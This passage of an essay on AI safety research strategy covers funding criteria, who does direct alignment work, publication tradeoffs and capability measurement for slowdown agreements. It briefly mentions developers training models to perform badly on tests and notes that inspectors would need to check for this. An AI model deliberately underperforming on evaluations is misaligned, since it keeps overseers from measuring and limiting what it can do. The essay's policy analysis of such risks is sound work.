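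Funders could also apply two tests, proposed by a forum user who writes as TW123, instead of asking whether a project is "real" alignment research. The first is whether the work has a chance of reducing the risk from AI, after counting any risk from faster progress. The second is whether markets, governments and the public provide too little incentive to do it. A project to make chatbots more pleasant would usually fail the second test, because customers already pay for that. A project to detect deception that customers would never notice could pass both. Funders wouldn't have to separate alignment from capabilities, but they would still have to estimate what a company would have done without the project.

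The 2026 forum post *PSA* suggests that incentives may be weakest for direct work on alignment. It argues that most of the AI safety community works indirectly, for example on policy, AI control or measuring capabilities, and that very few people try directly to make superintelligent systems share human values or follow instructions. Its rough list of those who do includes ARC, probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered researchers at universities or working alone. The DeepMind entry includes some research on debate, so the post counts part of scalable oversight as direct work. The list may be incomplete, since it covers only people known to a few writers and includes a line of question marks. The shortage is alarming if Soares's serial argument is right, but less so under Marks's plan, which needs people to align only the next generation of AI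 systems.

### Who receives a result

To check whether he is just helping Anthropic to win, Marks asks how he would feel if his research were public. If he thinks it would be good for every AI developer to know about it, he probably did not do it mainly to give Anthropic an advantage.

He admits that he has recently published less of his work, and that this may be a sign that he has chosen it poorly. He gives three reasons for publishing less. Much of the work is "boring", because it applies an obvious technique to mundane problems in Anthropic's training system. Some of it involves confidential information about that system. And some of it makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue for publishing it with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race, or who worry about speeding up competitors.

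The first two obstacles have partial remedies. A short note reporting that an obvious technique worked on a real product could save other safety teams time, and a company can sometimes describe a method without its confidential details. The third is harder to remedy because the research has already made at least one company's models more valuable. Anthropic keeps that advantage if Marks doesn't publish, and competitors can improve their models too if he does. Secrecy would also harm the science, as Marks himself argues.

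Ngo thinks the difficulty comes from the job itself. Marks had compared some safety researchers to wartime engineers who make weapons more precise, hoping to spare civilians but aware that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the comparison and said he would expect such engineers to have a lot of trouble publishing their results. The analogy also shows what might justify the work, since more precise weapons could kill fewer civilians, depending on how the army uses them.

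Alignment research can also help people build dangerous systems. A model that reliably follows instructions will follow instructions to help build a more dangerous model. A truthful model can give accurate technical advice to someone building an unsafe system. No technical result is therefore safe to share with everyone. Before sharing one, researchers need some idea of who will use it, what those people want and what they can do.

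For example, suppose a team trains a critic that finds subtle security flaws in code. Different recipients would probably use it differently:

| Who receives the critic | Likely benefit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One AI company | It checks its own models' code and corrects its training data | It gains a lead, while other companies' code goes unchecked |
| Government evaluators | They test new AI agents without relying on the developer's tools | Another part of government uses the critic for cyberattacks |
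| Safety teams at several companies | They can compare results and hold to a common standard | Product teams use it to train more capable programmers |
| Everyone | Outsiders can check the claims and find simpler methods | Criminals search for flaws before anyone repairs them |

The team can move from one row to another over time. It could give software developers time to fix the flaws in their software and then publish. It could also publish the method's error rate without the trained model, which would show outsiders how much to trust the method while giving attackers less to use. A forecast about recipients works better for a finished tool with an obvious use than for a new theory of intelligence, the kind of work that MIRI kept private.

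This kind of forecast is still uncertain, and Ngo would say it gives people another chance to rationalize. But it is much easier to predict what a company will do with a tool next month than how the tool will affect the world in ten years. Companies quickly adopt anything that makes their models do what customers or their own staff want, so a researcher can usually expect them to use a tool that does this.

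### Paying for research that everyone can read

One of Marks's favourite proposals is to require AI companies to spend a substantial amount of computing power on research that they make public. He thinks this would help coordinate a slowdown and increase investment in safety. A company that gave up the computing power on its own would fall behind its competitors, but a requirement on all of them would reduce that disadvantage.

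Suppose every company had to devote a fifth of its computing power to open research. A training run that would have taken 12 months would then take 15. But if the research led to a technique that cut the computing needed for training by a fifth, the run would take 12 months again. The extra open research might well be valuable, but the requirement would no longer slow training.

The requirement would also need a definition of acceptable research, because companies would have an incentive to count work they had already planned to do. TW123's second question would help, since it rules out research that the market already rewards. Regulators could also ask companies to report how closely a project's benchmarks track general capabilities. Even with both checks, a company could still choose harmless topics that teach nobody much. Outside researchers might make better use of the computing power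 if they, rather than the companies, chose the projects.

### Measurements for safety agreements

Agreements to slow down or limit AI also depend on capabilities research, because the parties need to know what they are limiting, which can be hard to measure. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, better prompting alone raised a model's score on exam questions by about eight percentage points. If an agreement had set its limit between the two scores, two laboratories using different prompts could have disagreed about whether the model exceeded it.

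To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to search for ways to get the best performance out of a model and check whether the developer had trained it to do badly on the test. A limit on one kind of ability would also push companies to improve abilities the test didn't measure. If only the developer knew how the measurement worked, rivals would have little reason to trust it, so the parties would need to study its weaknesses together and share at least some of what they learned.

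Campaigners for a pause often prefer to limit computing power, which is easier to count. A volunteer for PauseAI, an international campaign group, told Ngo that the group has always asked for international agreements on computing, enforced through the supply of chips. At first, this avoids arguments about benchmarks. But if better software halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, after three years a fixed limit would allow capabilities that had originally needed eight times that much computing. To decide when to tighten the limit, governments would have to measure software progress, and companies would hold some of the best evidence.

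Ngo worries that politicians could pass a law in the name of pausing AI that in practice lets only one party, the military or the president's favourite company control AI. Open measurements would help outsiders see when officials were exempting a favoured developer, but would not prevent such a law.

Publishing measurements could also speed up AI development. A better way to get answers from a model is useful to anyone who owns a similar one, and competitors can learn from a public score what is possible. The parties could reduce this effect by publishing scores, test procedures and known weaknesses, while giving inspectors confidential access to the model and its training details. Researchers who refused to study capabilities would be of little help in designing such a system, and the other parties would have no reason to rely on the system if researchers kept every result private.
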